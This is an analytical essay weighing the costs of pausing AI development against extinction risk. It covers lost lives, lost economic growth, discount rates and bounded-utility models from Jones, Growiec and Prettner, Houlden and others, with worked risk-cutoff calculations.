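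Which deaths account for the most lost years of life depends on whether AI can reverse ageing. About five million children die each year before their fifth birthday. If each would otherwise have lived another 70 years, they lose 350 million years of life in total. The 24 million people who die each year of noncommunicable diseases at 70 or over might have gained ten years each from better treatment, or 240 million years in total. On these assumptions, the children lose more years, although about a fifth as many of them die. If AI could make old people young again, everyone saved would gain about the same number of years, and the older group's loss would be nearly five times the children's.

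The total number of years lost varies far more across forecasts than the split between young and old does. If each of this year's 63.6 million deaths took away ten years of life, the loss would average about four weeks for every person alive. At Bostrom's 1,400 years per death, it would average almost 11 years. An estimate of the harm from delay that counts only deaths therefore omits most of the difference between modest and ambitious forecasts.

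Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer is not a significant gain. Accepting it would remove most of the 24 million older deaths from the count. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that old age seems less worth having because it now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might cure or relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and those who were still alive a year later would give up even less. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, even in poor health, but it doesn't show how much they would value a fifth century of life.

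### Harming people or withholding a benefit

Opponents of a pause often say that it would harm billions of people. If someone blocks a cancer patient's cure until she dies, it makes no difference to her whether others call this a harm or a lost benefit. These opponents compare a government that stops AI companies by force to a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating. The gunman clearly harms the patient, even though the disease kills her.

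Supporters of regulation reply that failing to provide a cure is different from causing a disease. A patient can sue a factory whose pollution gave her cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered the treatment. Whether someone used force doesn't settle the question either. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using force. Someone who forces a scientist to retire wrongs her, but has not obviously wronged every patient her discoveries might have saved.

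A pause today looks more like the forced retirement than the gunman at the operating table. The cures don't exist, nobody knows who would have received them, and the patients have no claim on research that companies haven't done yet. The gunman comparison would be stronger if AI had already produced a working drug and a government kept it from dying people. But governments routinely hold back new drugs until trials are complete, as one of Piper's commenters notes, and some patients die waiting. Most people accept this because an unsafe drug could kill others.

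The law is an imperfect guide here, since a court may reject a claim merely because nobody can prove who would have survived. People who insist that a pause merely withholds a benefit can still agree that those who die lose something of great value. The dispute doesn't change the number of deaths, but it may change how much weight they get. For example, someone who gave a death from a late cure one-tenth the weight of a death caused by AI would cut the break-even risk reduction for 62 million deaths from about 0.75 percentage points to 0.075. Someone who considers a pause a full harm would weigh the two kinds of death equally and keep the figure at 0.75. Opponents of a pause who want a higher figure would have to argue that blocking a cure is worse than releasing an AI that kills people, and the comparison with the gunman doesn't show that.

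## Counting the output lost in a year of delay

People who live through a delay also lose the extra income they would have earned with AI. Losing "a year of growth" can mean losing a few days' income or many years' income, depending on whether AI would raise incomes once, raise the growth rate permanently, or raise it only until the economy reaches a limit.

### Three income paths

Suppose AI makes the economy 50% larger as soon as it arrives, and growth continues at 2% a year. If AI comes a year late, people lose half a year's income during that year. After that, they are as rich as they would have been without the delay.

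Estimates of such one-off gains differ greatly. Wachter, in a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports Acemoglu's low estimate as a total productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. If that gain came a year late, people would lose two or three days' income. The paper's own estimate is based on how much companies are investing in AI. Productivity would soon have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the last dollar invested to break even, and delaying that gain by a year would cost 1.7 years' income. Companies can be wrong about what their investments will earn, so the higher figure is evidence of what they expect from AI rather than of what it will do.

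Now suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year permanently. An economy that gets AI a year late grows by 2% in that year instead of 10%. Afterwards it grows just as fast as it would have done, but it never makes up the lost ground:

income with the delay ÷ income without it = e^(0.02 − 0.10) ≈ 0.923

Income is therefore about 7.7% lower at every later date, and the amount of money lost rises with income. Because the economy still grows by 2% during the delay, it reaches each level of income about ten months late rather than twelve. If AI would raise growth only to 5%, the loss is about 3% of income. These percentages assume continuous growth, and compounding once a year gives 7.3% and 2.9%.

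Fast growth might also stop. Suppose it continues at 10% a year until the economy is ten times its present size and then ends, perhaps because land or energy has run short. If AI arrives on time, the economy reaches that limit after 23 years. If AI arrives a year late, income is 7.7% lower for most of that period, but the gap closes when the economy reaches the limit, ten months later than it would have. In total, people lose about seven years' worth of today's income.

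A delay of this kind replaces ten months at the highest income with ten months at today's, so a higher limit means a larger loss. At the hundredfold limit that Erdil and Besiroglu suggest, a year's delay would cost about 79 years' worth of today's income.

Until growth nears a limit, nobody could tell whether it will eventually stop or continue forever. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's growth forecasts for 2050 are compatible with either.

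### Three per cent of world output

Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts to put world output in 2026 at just over $128 trillion. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 5%, a year's delay would cost about 3% of output, or $3.8 trillion a year at the economy's present size. Both figures use market exchange rates, which understate what people in poorer countries can buy, because things like rent and haircuts cost less there. The IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives a total adjusted for these price differences, $222.8 trillion, and 3% of that is about $6.7 trillion.

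A rise in growth from 2% to 5% is a reasonable simplification of the panel's forecasts. The IMF expects growth in 2031 of 1.5% in advanced economies and 4.0% in developing ones. The panel's median forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI progress are 5% and nearly 6%, or about 3.5 and two percentage points higher. If AI caused the whole difference and the faster growth were permanent, starting it a year late would cost advanced economies about 3.4% of their income and developing ones about 2%.

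The $3.8 trillion loss recurs every year and grows with the economy. Its total value today depends on the discount rate. The table assumes that AI would have its effect now if it were not delayed, and that output would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| What AI would do | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise output by 50% once | $65 trillion | $64 trillion | $63 trillion | $62 trillion |
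| Raise growth to 5% until output is ten times today's | $690 trillion | $290 trillion | $170 trillion | $110 trillion |
| Raise growth to 5% for ever | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | $190 trillion |

The discount rate hardly affects the cost of postponing a one-off gain, because the whole loss falls within a year. It matters much more if the faster growth is permanent, because the loss then grows by 5% a year. At a discount rate of 5% or less, the discounted yearly losses never shrink, so their total has no limit. At 6% the total is about $375 trillion, twice the total at 7%. The present value of lost growth therefore depends mostly on the discount rate an economist chooses and how long they assume the growth will last.

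### Published dollar estimates

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy estimates the value of a small, temporary increase in growth. He supposes that growth in American income per person rises from its usual 2% to 2.1% for one year, then returns to 2%. Each American gains about $90 in the first year and continues to earn more than they otherwise would have. Over the 25 years that the average American has left to work, $90 a year for 340 million people comes to $765 billion. Clancy adds $479 billion for longer lives, for a total of about $1.2 trillion.

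Missing three percentage points of growth for a year would cost 30 times as much income. By Clancy's method, Americans would lose $2,700 a year each, or $23 trillion over 25 years. He does not discount this income or let the annual gain rise as the economy grows. A fuller model that includes discounting, rising gains, population changes and benefits to people not yet born also gives $1.2 trillion for the original example. Neither calculation subtracts possible harm from faster progress.

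*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post by a private investor, gives a much larger figure. He estimates that a two-year pause starting in 2028 would cost $112 trillion in AI revenue by 2040, in present value. Very little of this loss would come during the pause. Revenue would be $1.8 trillion lower in 2028 and 2029 together, but $175 trillion lower in 2040 alone.

The gap in 2040 comes partly from compounding and partly from an assumption that regulators hold AI progress to half speed after the pause. Delaying the no-pause revenues by two years would alone remove about $340 trillion by 2040, before discounting. In the investor's model, the loss is about $540 trillion, so more than a third of it comes from the slower progress after the pause.

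AI revenue is also a poor measure of lost output, because some of the money would otherwise go to other businesses. In the same model, S&P 500 share prices fall by 27.5% after a one-year pause and 29.6% after a four-year one. These figures are too close together to show what an extra year of delay would cost. The model's implied loss in the value of AI companies is $840 trillion, although its value for the whole S&P 500 is $72 trillion. The investor warns that his numbers depend on "some fairly arbitrary assumptions".

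Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, compares forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% a year to growth. He finds that the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts nears a quadrillion dollars by 2035. He describes this as more than ten years of current world output, but at $128 trillion a year it is closer to eight. AI Frontiers, which published the article, explains that he applied every growth rate to American GDP, including rates that forecasters meant for the whole world.

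The quadrillion must be a total for the decade, because American output is now about $33 trillion a year and would reach only about $350 trillion a year by 2035 at 30% growth. The total compares explosive growth with almost no effect from AI, so it is of little use for estimating the effect of a short delay. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 30%, starting a year late would leave output about a quarter lower at each later date.

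### Whether the future has an end

These estimates assume that a delay doesn't change how long humanity lasts, which the philosopher Toby Ord questions in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines moving all kinds of progress forward by a year, including science, the economy, culture and moral norms. Because life has generally been getting better, people would be better off on most dates, but whether the future as a whole would be better depends on how it ends.

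If humanity ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, moving progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final quality, which could be far higher. But progress itself might cause the end. Suppose scientists will one day discover a weapon that kills everyone soon afterwards. Moving progress forward also brings that discovery forward, so people lose a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

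A delay has the opposite effects. Suppose the final year is worth ten times as much as a year today. If the end date is fixed, delaying all progress by a year replaces a year worth 10 with a year worth 1, for a loss of 9. If progress causes the end, the delay also postpones the end, adding a year worth 1, for a gain of 1. On these numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance that progress will cause the end is above 90%. If the final year is only twice as good as today's, the threshold falls to 50%. Ord does not estimate this chance, and he stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad.

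One reply is that people may reasonably discount the future. At 1% a year, a year of life a thousand years from now has almost no weight, so the answer depends on what happens in the coming decades. Ord answers that the case for progress would then rest on impatience, and that people today would gain at the expense of those alive at the end. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts that the case for speeding up is much less clear without discounting, although progress has mostly been good for society so far.

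*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites a paper by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that faster growth can make humanity safer. If each stage of technology brings some danger every year, moving through the stages faster leaves less time for a disaster. Richer people may also be willing to give up more consumption for safety. This answers Ord's critique well if the danger builds up year by year, but less well if it comes from inventing something, because people then face the same risk however soon they invent it.

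Progress might also lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Ord thinks this benefit is small, since natural disasters pose little risk of extinction and technology seems to have created larger risks. He is more open to speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others, which he calls differential progress. A pause in AI would be an example, because most other research would continue. His argument about moving all progress together therefore doesn't settle whether a pause would be good.

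The dollar totals omit one benefit of delay. If AI is going to kill everyone when it arrives, a year's delay gives people another year of life at present incomes. Discounting barely reduces the value of that year if advanced AI is close.

### Dollars for people who are already rich

A dollar total weights every dollar equally, whoever receives it. A 3% loss is $2,700 for an American with an income of $90,000 and $30 for someone who lives on $1,000. In the total, the American's loss counts 90 times as much. With log utility, the two losses are equally bad, and if γ is 2, the poorer person's loss is 90 times as bad.

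So far, the AI boom has helped some countries much more than others. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for computer chips and other AI equipment. The war in Iran and high oil prices cause part of the unevenness, and chip purchases don't directly measure the benefits of advanced AI. But if the gains continue to go mainly to rich countries, a dollar total will make a delay look worse than it would be for most people.

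The same problem arises over time, because much of the lost income would have gone to people far richer than people are today. In the table's example of 5% growth up to a limit, more than half of the undiscounted $690 trillion loss falls in years when world output is already at least five times today's.

Economists allow for this by discounting future dollars more heavily when they expect people to be richer. A common rule is

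discount rate for dollars = rate of pure time preference + γ × growth in consumption per person

Suppose pure time preference is 1% a year and consumption per person grows by 5% a year. If γ is 1, the discount rate is 6%, and starting permanent 5% growth a year late costs about $375 trillion. If γ is 2, the rate is 11% and the cost is about $60 trillion. The lost output is the same in both cases, but a higher γ assumes that extra consumption is worth less as people get richer.

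Under that assumption, even explosive growth can justify only a small risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI that raises growth to 30% a year, enough to make output almost 14 times as large within a decade. With a γ of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, developing the AI is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

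## Why great wealth may add little: bounded utility

The risk that faster growth can justify depends largely on how much people would gain from becoming very rich. If utility has a ceiling and today's Americans are already close to it, even unlimited wealth would add little to their lives. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the journal version of the paper that the risk cutoff comes from, examines this possibility with two models. Society chooses how long to use a dangerous AI in the first model, and makes a single choice about whether to have AI at all in the second.

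### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones imagines a planner who decides for everybody and wants the highest expected welfare. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and consumption then stays at the higher level for ever if humanity survives. After T years of use, consumption is e^(gT) times its present level and the chance of survival is e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ is the risk of extinction per year of use.

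One more year of use is worthwhile if people would value the extra consumption more than the safety they give up. If a year of life is worth v years of consumption, the added risk costs δ × v and the added growth brings g. The planner should therefore run the AI until

v = g/δ

Population size and the discount rate cancel because they multiply both sides equally. For Americans today, v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is about 6. At 10% growth and 1% risk, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

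The level of consumption at which v reaches 10 depends on γ. With log utility (γ = 1), v equals 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. For comparison, US GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Growing 55-fold takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The AI then runs for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it runs for 2.4 years, with a 2% chance.

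If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts the AI, whatever γ is. But this result is sensitive to v, the value of a year of life. If v were 4.5, as a $10 million VSL and more recent consumption figures would give, a planner with log utility would run the AI for five years and accept a total risk of almost 10%. Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up", and that he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

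Accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction also gains less than a 55-fold rise in consumption suggests. With log utility, the rise increases the utility of a year of life from 6 to 10, but the chance of extinction reduces the expected utility to 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would bring nearly four-fifths of the expected gain, with an 18% risk of extinction.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people's instincts differ, and that this could justify more caution. For example, if extinction had a utility of −2 instead of zero, the best length of time to use AI under log utility would fall from 40 years to 20.

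### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

Jones's first model exaggerates what AI adds, because the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, lets it keep growing at 2% a year. AI then adds eight percentage points of growth a year rather than ten, and extinction destroys a richer future. With a γ of 1.01, which is close to log utility, the optimal time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With a γ of 2 and a discount rate below 7%, it becomes best never to start the AI. Houlden finds that ordinary growth matters less if AI raises growth to 30%.

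He also models a pause during which safety research makes the AI less dangerous. In these examples, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk, and a six-month pause lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. He reports that the pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and he mentions losses of around 0.4%.

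Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the annual risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. He originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he added a correction explaining that his code had found answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The new code finds worthwhile pauses that were missing from the original table.

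With γ at 2, a 2% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, solving his model gives a best pause of about 14 years, which raises welfare by about 1% compared with no pause. The correction doesn't cover the six-month results, but they may need checking too, because a six-month pause brings a very small gain on the same assumptions, while Houlden reports gains only for low values of γ.

These results assume that waiting makes AI safer at a steady rate. Houlden warns that a pause is unlikely to do so unless people also invest in safety research, and he advises against taking his numbers too literally.

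### Adopting AI for good, or never

The risk cutoff comes from Jones's second model. In that model, consumption grows by 10% a year with AI and 2% without it, and death rates stay the same. The effective discount rate is 2% a year.

The derivation of the risk cutoff for a γ of 2 starts from the utility of a year of life, which is 7 − 1/c. With infinite consumption, utility would be 7 every year, for a discounted total of 7/0.02, or 350. The 1/c term is the shortfall from that maximum of 7 a year. It starts at 1 and shrinks at the growth rate, g, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + g).

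Welfare without AI = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

Welfare with AI = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

Risk cutoff = 1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 4.9%

If AI made consumption infinite at once, there would be no shortfall, and the cutoff would be 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. The table gives Jones's cutoffs for three values of γ and the utility ceiling each implies.

| γ | Utility ceiling (today's utility is 6) | Cutoff at 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption |
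|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

A ceiling on utility makes extra wealth unimportant only if people are already close to it. With a γ of 1.01, utility has a ceiling too, but people would need about 10^30 times today's consumption to get halfway to it. With a γ of 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature assumes a γ above 1.

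A singularity here means growth that makes consumption infinite. In an interview for Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024), Jones says growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is an exaggeration even if γ is 2, since 10% growth then brings two-thirds of the gain from infinite consumption. Near log utility the claim is badly wrong, given the gap between 35% and 93.4%.

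Small differences in γ can change whether AI is worth the risk. With 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is about 10% when γ is 1.5, roughly twice the cutoff when γ is 2. A planner who put the risk at 10%, the higher of the survey medians that Jones cites, would be nearly indifferent about AI if γ were 1.5 but would reject it if γ were 2.

A planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious if utility is close to its ceiling. When Jones cuts the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people near the ceiling anyway, so a patient planner gives up little by refusing AI. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does, unless AI also lowers death rates.

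With log utility, patience can have the opposite effect, because a faster-growing economy's lead keeps widening. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, the log-utility cutoff for 30% growth is 34% at a discount rate of 5% and 88% at a rate of 0.2%.

### Why the cutoffs in *The Economics of p(doom)* are so low

Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are far below Jones's when utility has a ceiling. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their cutoff is 45% with log utility, 0.28% when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% when γ is 2. Jones's cutoff of 4.9% is more than 4,000 times the last figure, even though he assumes much slower growth with AI.

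Most of the difference comes from the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner set it at a minimum subsistence level, and their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 2, utility is then within about 0.002% of its ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with the six years Jones derives from the value of a statistical life (VSL).

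The mismatch shrinks as γ falls. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption if γ is 1.5, and about 11 with log utility, which is fairly close to Jones's figure. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, Growiec and Prettner's own growth and discount rates give a cutoff of about 16% with γ at 1.5 and 8% with γ at 2. Their very low cutoffs are therefore poor evidence that growth can't justify a risk of a few per cent.

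They also consider an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only after some years of fast growth. At the same growth and discount rates, their planner with log utility would accept that AI if extinction came at least 42 years after its arrival. With γ at 1.5, the minimum rises to 196 years, or about 63 if a year of life is valued at six years of consumption. The planner accepts certain extinction largely because of discounting. At 3% a year, everything more than 42 years from now makes up only 28% of the value of a steady, endless future.

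Danger might also grow with the economy. Growiec and Prettner modelled this by letting the annual risk of extinction rise with consumption towards an upper limit. With γ at 1.5, AI is worthwhile in their model only if that limit is below 0.009% a year. This figure has the same problem of relying on an extremely high value of life.

### Whether gamma stays the same for the very rich

Growiec and Prettner use values of γ from 0.7 to 2, which they say comfortably includes the reasonable estimates in the literature. They cite studies by Hall (1988), Chetty (2006) and Guvenen (2006), and prefer values above 1 because most of the estimates are. But utility has no ceiling when γ is 0.7, while in Jones's calibration a γ of 2 puts the ceiling only a sixth above today's utility.

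Economists estimate γ from decisions people make at ordinary incomes, such as how much to save or work. Even a perfect estimate from such decisions wouldn't show whether γ stays the same when people are many times richer. Doubling today's consumption raises utility by 0.7 with log utility and by 0.5 with γ at 2, so the choice between them makes little difference at first. At 55 times today's consumption, the gains are 4 and about 1. The forecasts that AI will barely change life satisfaction are compatible with a low ceiling on utility but don't establish one.

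Suppose log utility is correct up to ten times today's consumption, and consumption beyond that adds nothing. In Jones's second model, the cutoff at 10% growth then falls from about 36% to 12%. So two-thirds of the risk that a planner with log utility would accept is for the sake of making people more than ten times as rich as Americans are now. Hardly anyone has ever been that rich, and those who have are not typical.

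The models also assume that γ determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept, though economists have measured it only as how much a person wants to keep consumption steady over time. Growiec and Prettner say the connection between the two isn't obvious, and that their results need "due caution".

They give reasons why society's attitude to the risk might differ from an individual's. Evolution may have made people more averse to dangers that strike everyone at once than to dangers of the same size that strike people separately, because a population can recover if some of its members survive. That would make humanity more cautious than γ suggests. But the decision may rest with a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may be much more willing to gamble than most people.

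### Poorer people have more to gain

Jones's ceiling on utility is close partly because he starts from average American consumption of $40,000 a year. With γ at 2, a person who consumes $20,000 has a utility of 5 instead of 6. If AI raised her consumption growth from 2% to 10%, her risk cutoff would be 10%, about twice the average American's. With infinite consumption, her cutoff would be 14%. In the first model, she would run the AI for about five years at an annual risk of 2%, whereas the average American wouldn't start it.

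These figures assume that her consumption would grow as fast as everyone else's. If the gains from AI went mainly to people who are already rich, she would face the same risk of extinction for much less benefit. Rich and poor people could therefore disagree about AI even if they had the same γ and agreed about how dangerous it was.

Jones's calibration stops making sense at lower incomes. With γ at 2, utility is zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone who consumes less would be better off dead. The world's poorest people live on far less and plainly value their lives. With log utility, the zero point is only about $100 a year.

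Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem by setting the zero point so low, but with γ at 2 that makes the value of a year of life implausibly high. No single curve with that γ fits both the American VSL and the lives of the very poor. Log utility comes much closer to fitting both, which is some evidence for a γ near 1 at incomes below American levels. It doesn't rule out a higher γ at incomes above those levels, which matter most for AI's effects on rich countries.

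### New goods could raise the ceiling

Jones assumes a fixed ceiling on utility, but new products could raise it. Houlden attributes this objection to a 2023 paper by Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited money today can probably live better than someone with unlimited money could a thousand years ago, because they can buy things that didn't exist then, such as antibiotics and telephone calls.

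A small rise in the ceiling would raise the cutoff a lot. If AI immediately brought new goods that added 1 to the utility of every year of life, the ceiling would rise from 7 to 8 and, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff would go from 4.9% to 17%. If people would have invented the same goods without AI 50 years later, the cutoff would be about 12%, and if they would have invented them only 10 years later, it would be less than 7%.

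New goods would have to be very valuable to add 1 to utility, though, because that gain would be worth as much to an average American as infinite amounts of everything money can buy now. Better phones and cheaper holidays would probably not be enough. Medicines that gave people many more healthy years might be, but Jones models those separately, as a fall in the death rate.

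## What changes when AI also lowers death rates

With γ at 2, infinite wealth would make each year of an average American's life only a sixth better, while living twice as long would give her twice as many years. Better medicine can therefore add much more to a life than extra consumption can, so Jones's planner will accept a much higher risk of extinction if AI also lowers death rates.

### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

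Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change a person's chance of being alive in a given year. If ordinary causes kill people at a rate of m a year and AI adds an extinction risk of δ a year, the chance of surviving for T years is

e^(−(m + δ)T)

If AI cut a woman's annual risk of dying of disease from 1% to 0.5% but added a 0.5% annual risk of killing everyone, her chance of survival would stay the same. In his 2025 slides, Jones says that each person dies either of cancer or of AI and that only the total risk matters, although many people would consider extinction worse.

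### Halving the death rate

In Jones's main example, AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year as soon as it arrives, so life expectancy doubles to 200 years. He keeps the other assumptions he used for his earlier cutoffs.

| γ | Cutoff at 10% growth, same mortality | Cutoff at 10% growth, half the mortality | Cutoff with infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
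| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Lower mortality reduces the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, because more people survive to enjoy each future year. With γ at 2, welfare without AI is still 325, and the rest of the calculation is

Welfare with AI = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) ≈ 458

Risk cutoff = 1 − 325/458 ≈ 29.0%

Almost all of the increase comes from medicine. If AI halved mortality but growth stayed at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%. When people are close to the ceiling on utility, every year of life is worth about the same, and the cutoff is roughly

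1 − (effective discount rate with AI ÷ effective discount rate without AI)

In this case that is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Doubling life expectancy doesn't justify a 50% risk here because Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year for reasons other than mortality. Raising that rate to 3% would lower the cutoff for a γ of 2 from 29% to about 18%.

### Why less discounting pushes the cutoff above 90%

A planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk when utility has a ceiling and AI doesn't lower mortality, but may accept far more risk if AI does lower mortality. To show this, Jones lowers the part of the discount rate that doesn't come from mortality from 1% to −0.45%. This part is pure time preference minus the birth rate, so it is negative when the birth rate exceeds pure time preference.

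With mortality included, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The approximate formula then gives a cutoff of 1 − 0.05/0.55, or 91%. Jones's exact figures, for an AI that also makes consumption infinite, are 99.2% when γ is 1.01, 91.2% when γ is 2 and 91.0% when γ is 3. He says the results for 10% growth are very similar.

The cutoffs are so high because an effective discount rate near zero gives great weight to the distant future. At a rate of 0.55%, a constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth 182 times one year's benefit, and at 0.05% it is worth 2,000 times as much as one year's benefit. If the rate with AI fell to zero, its total value would be infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

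Much of this value comes from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so halving mortality permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point a year. After 1,000 years, the population would be about 150 times as large as it would be if mortality hadn't fallen. If pure time preference is zero, his numbers imply that the population would halve every 126 years without AI, and that AI would almost stop the decline.

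Jones acknowledges the concern about the fixed birth rate and offers another example to show that his conclusion doesn't depend on it. He imagines a world with N births a year, where everyone lives for LE years and nobody discounts the future. Total welfare each year is

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

Doubling lifespans doubles the population, and so doubles total welfare if humanity survives. A planner who maximizes total welfare would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to double lifespans.

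This example avoids endless extra population growth, but it still assumes a constant number of births. If people who lived twice as long had children half as often, population size and total welfare would stay the same. The planner would then accept no risk for longer lives. Houlden points out that the mortality results follow from total utilitarianism, under which an extra person has the same value however many people already exist.

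A later version of Jones's model, which Houlden describes, uses one discount rate for a person's own future and another for future generations. If people discount their own futures at 1% a year, halving mortality makes a lifetime worth about a third more. That justifies a risk of about 25%, however much weight the planner gives to future generations. Jones reports a similar figure in his slides for a γ of 3 and says it holds even when the social discount rate falls to zero. The 25% figure is a better guide than the 90% cutoffs for anyone who values long lives for the sake of the people living them.

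A short delay can lose little value even when the cutoff is very high. With γ at 2, 10% growth and half the mortality, delaying AI by a year lowers the value of a successful outcome by about 0.6%. If the risk of extinction is small, the delay must reduce it by about 0.6 percentage points to break even, compared with 0.2 points if AI doesn't affect mortality. In the low-discounting case, the break-even figure is about 0.5 points, even though the cutoff is 91%. In both cases, most of the loss comes from the extra 0.5% of people who die during the year.

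### Would people live to 200?

Jones argues that an AI capable of raising growth to 10% would surely improve medicine too, but he assumes the 200-year life expectancy rather than deriving it from growth. Amodei's 150 years is similarly ambitious, but the Forecasting Research Institute panel's life expectancy forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress differ by only ten years.

If AI raised life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 years to 110, the cutoff at 10% growth would be about 9% with γ at 2 and 6% with γ at 3. Both are well above his cutoffs without any medical benefit but far below 29.0% and 26.5%. The comparison is rough because the ten-year gap isn't the full effect of having AI.

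The panel's forecast is also for 2100, while mortality in Jones's model falls immediately. If mortality didn't halve until 30 years after AI arrived, the cutoff for a γ of 2 would be about 20%.

In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy only because the rate is the same at every age. In Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), *The economic value of targeting aging*, American death rates rise by about 10% with each year of age, so they double roughly every seven years. Halving them at every age would give a 70-year-old the current death rate of a 63-year-old and add only about seven years to life expectancy. To double life expectancy by lowering death rates in the same proportion at every age, they would have to be about 2,000 times lower.

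Slowing ageing would be a more plausible way to achieve such a large gain, since death rates would rise less steeply with age. Jones's cutoffs of 25% to 30% therefore apply to an AI that largely overcomes ageing. An AI that prevented half the deaths at each age would justify much less risk.

### What people would pay for longer lives

Other economists have estimated the value of smaller gains in lifespan. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimates that the roughly 30 years Americans gained in life expectancy during the 20th century are worth over $1.2 million per person. Men who were 30 in 2000 could expect to live 11.3 years longer than men of that age in 1900. By the paper's estimates, such a man should be roughly indifferent between keeping those extra years and giving them up for $1 million.

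Murphy and Topel estimate that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to present and future Americans. At the 3.5% discount rate they use for future births, that is equivalent to a steady benefit of about $1.75 trillion a year, which is roughly what a year's delay would cost.

They also find that medical advances raise each other's value, because someone who survives a heart attack has more to gain from a cancer cure. Falls in American mortality after 1970 made further progress about 18% more valuable. Adding up separate estimates for each disease would therefore undervalue an AI that cured many of them.

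Slowing ageing would affect many diseases at once. Scott and colleagues estimate that slowing it enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion. The value per year barely falls over that range. People already alive would receive about four-fifths of the benefit.

The ten-year gain is worth about $7.2 trillion a year at a 2% interest rate, or a third of American GDP in 2019, so delaying it by a year would cost about that much. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later study by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, estimates that each extra year of life expectancy is worth about 4% to 5% of GDP a year.

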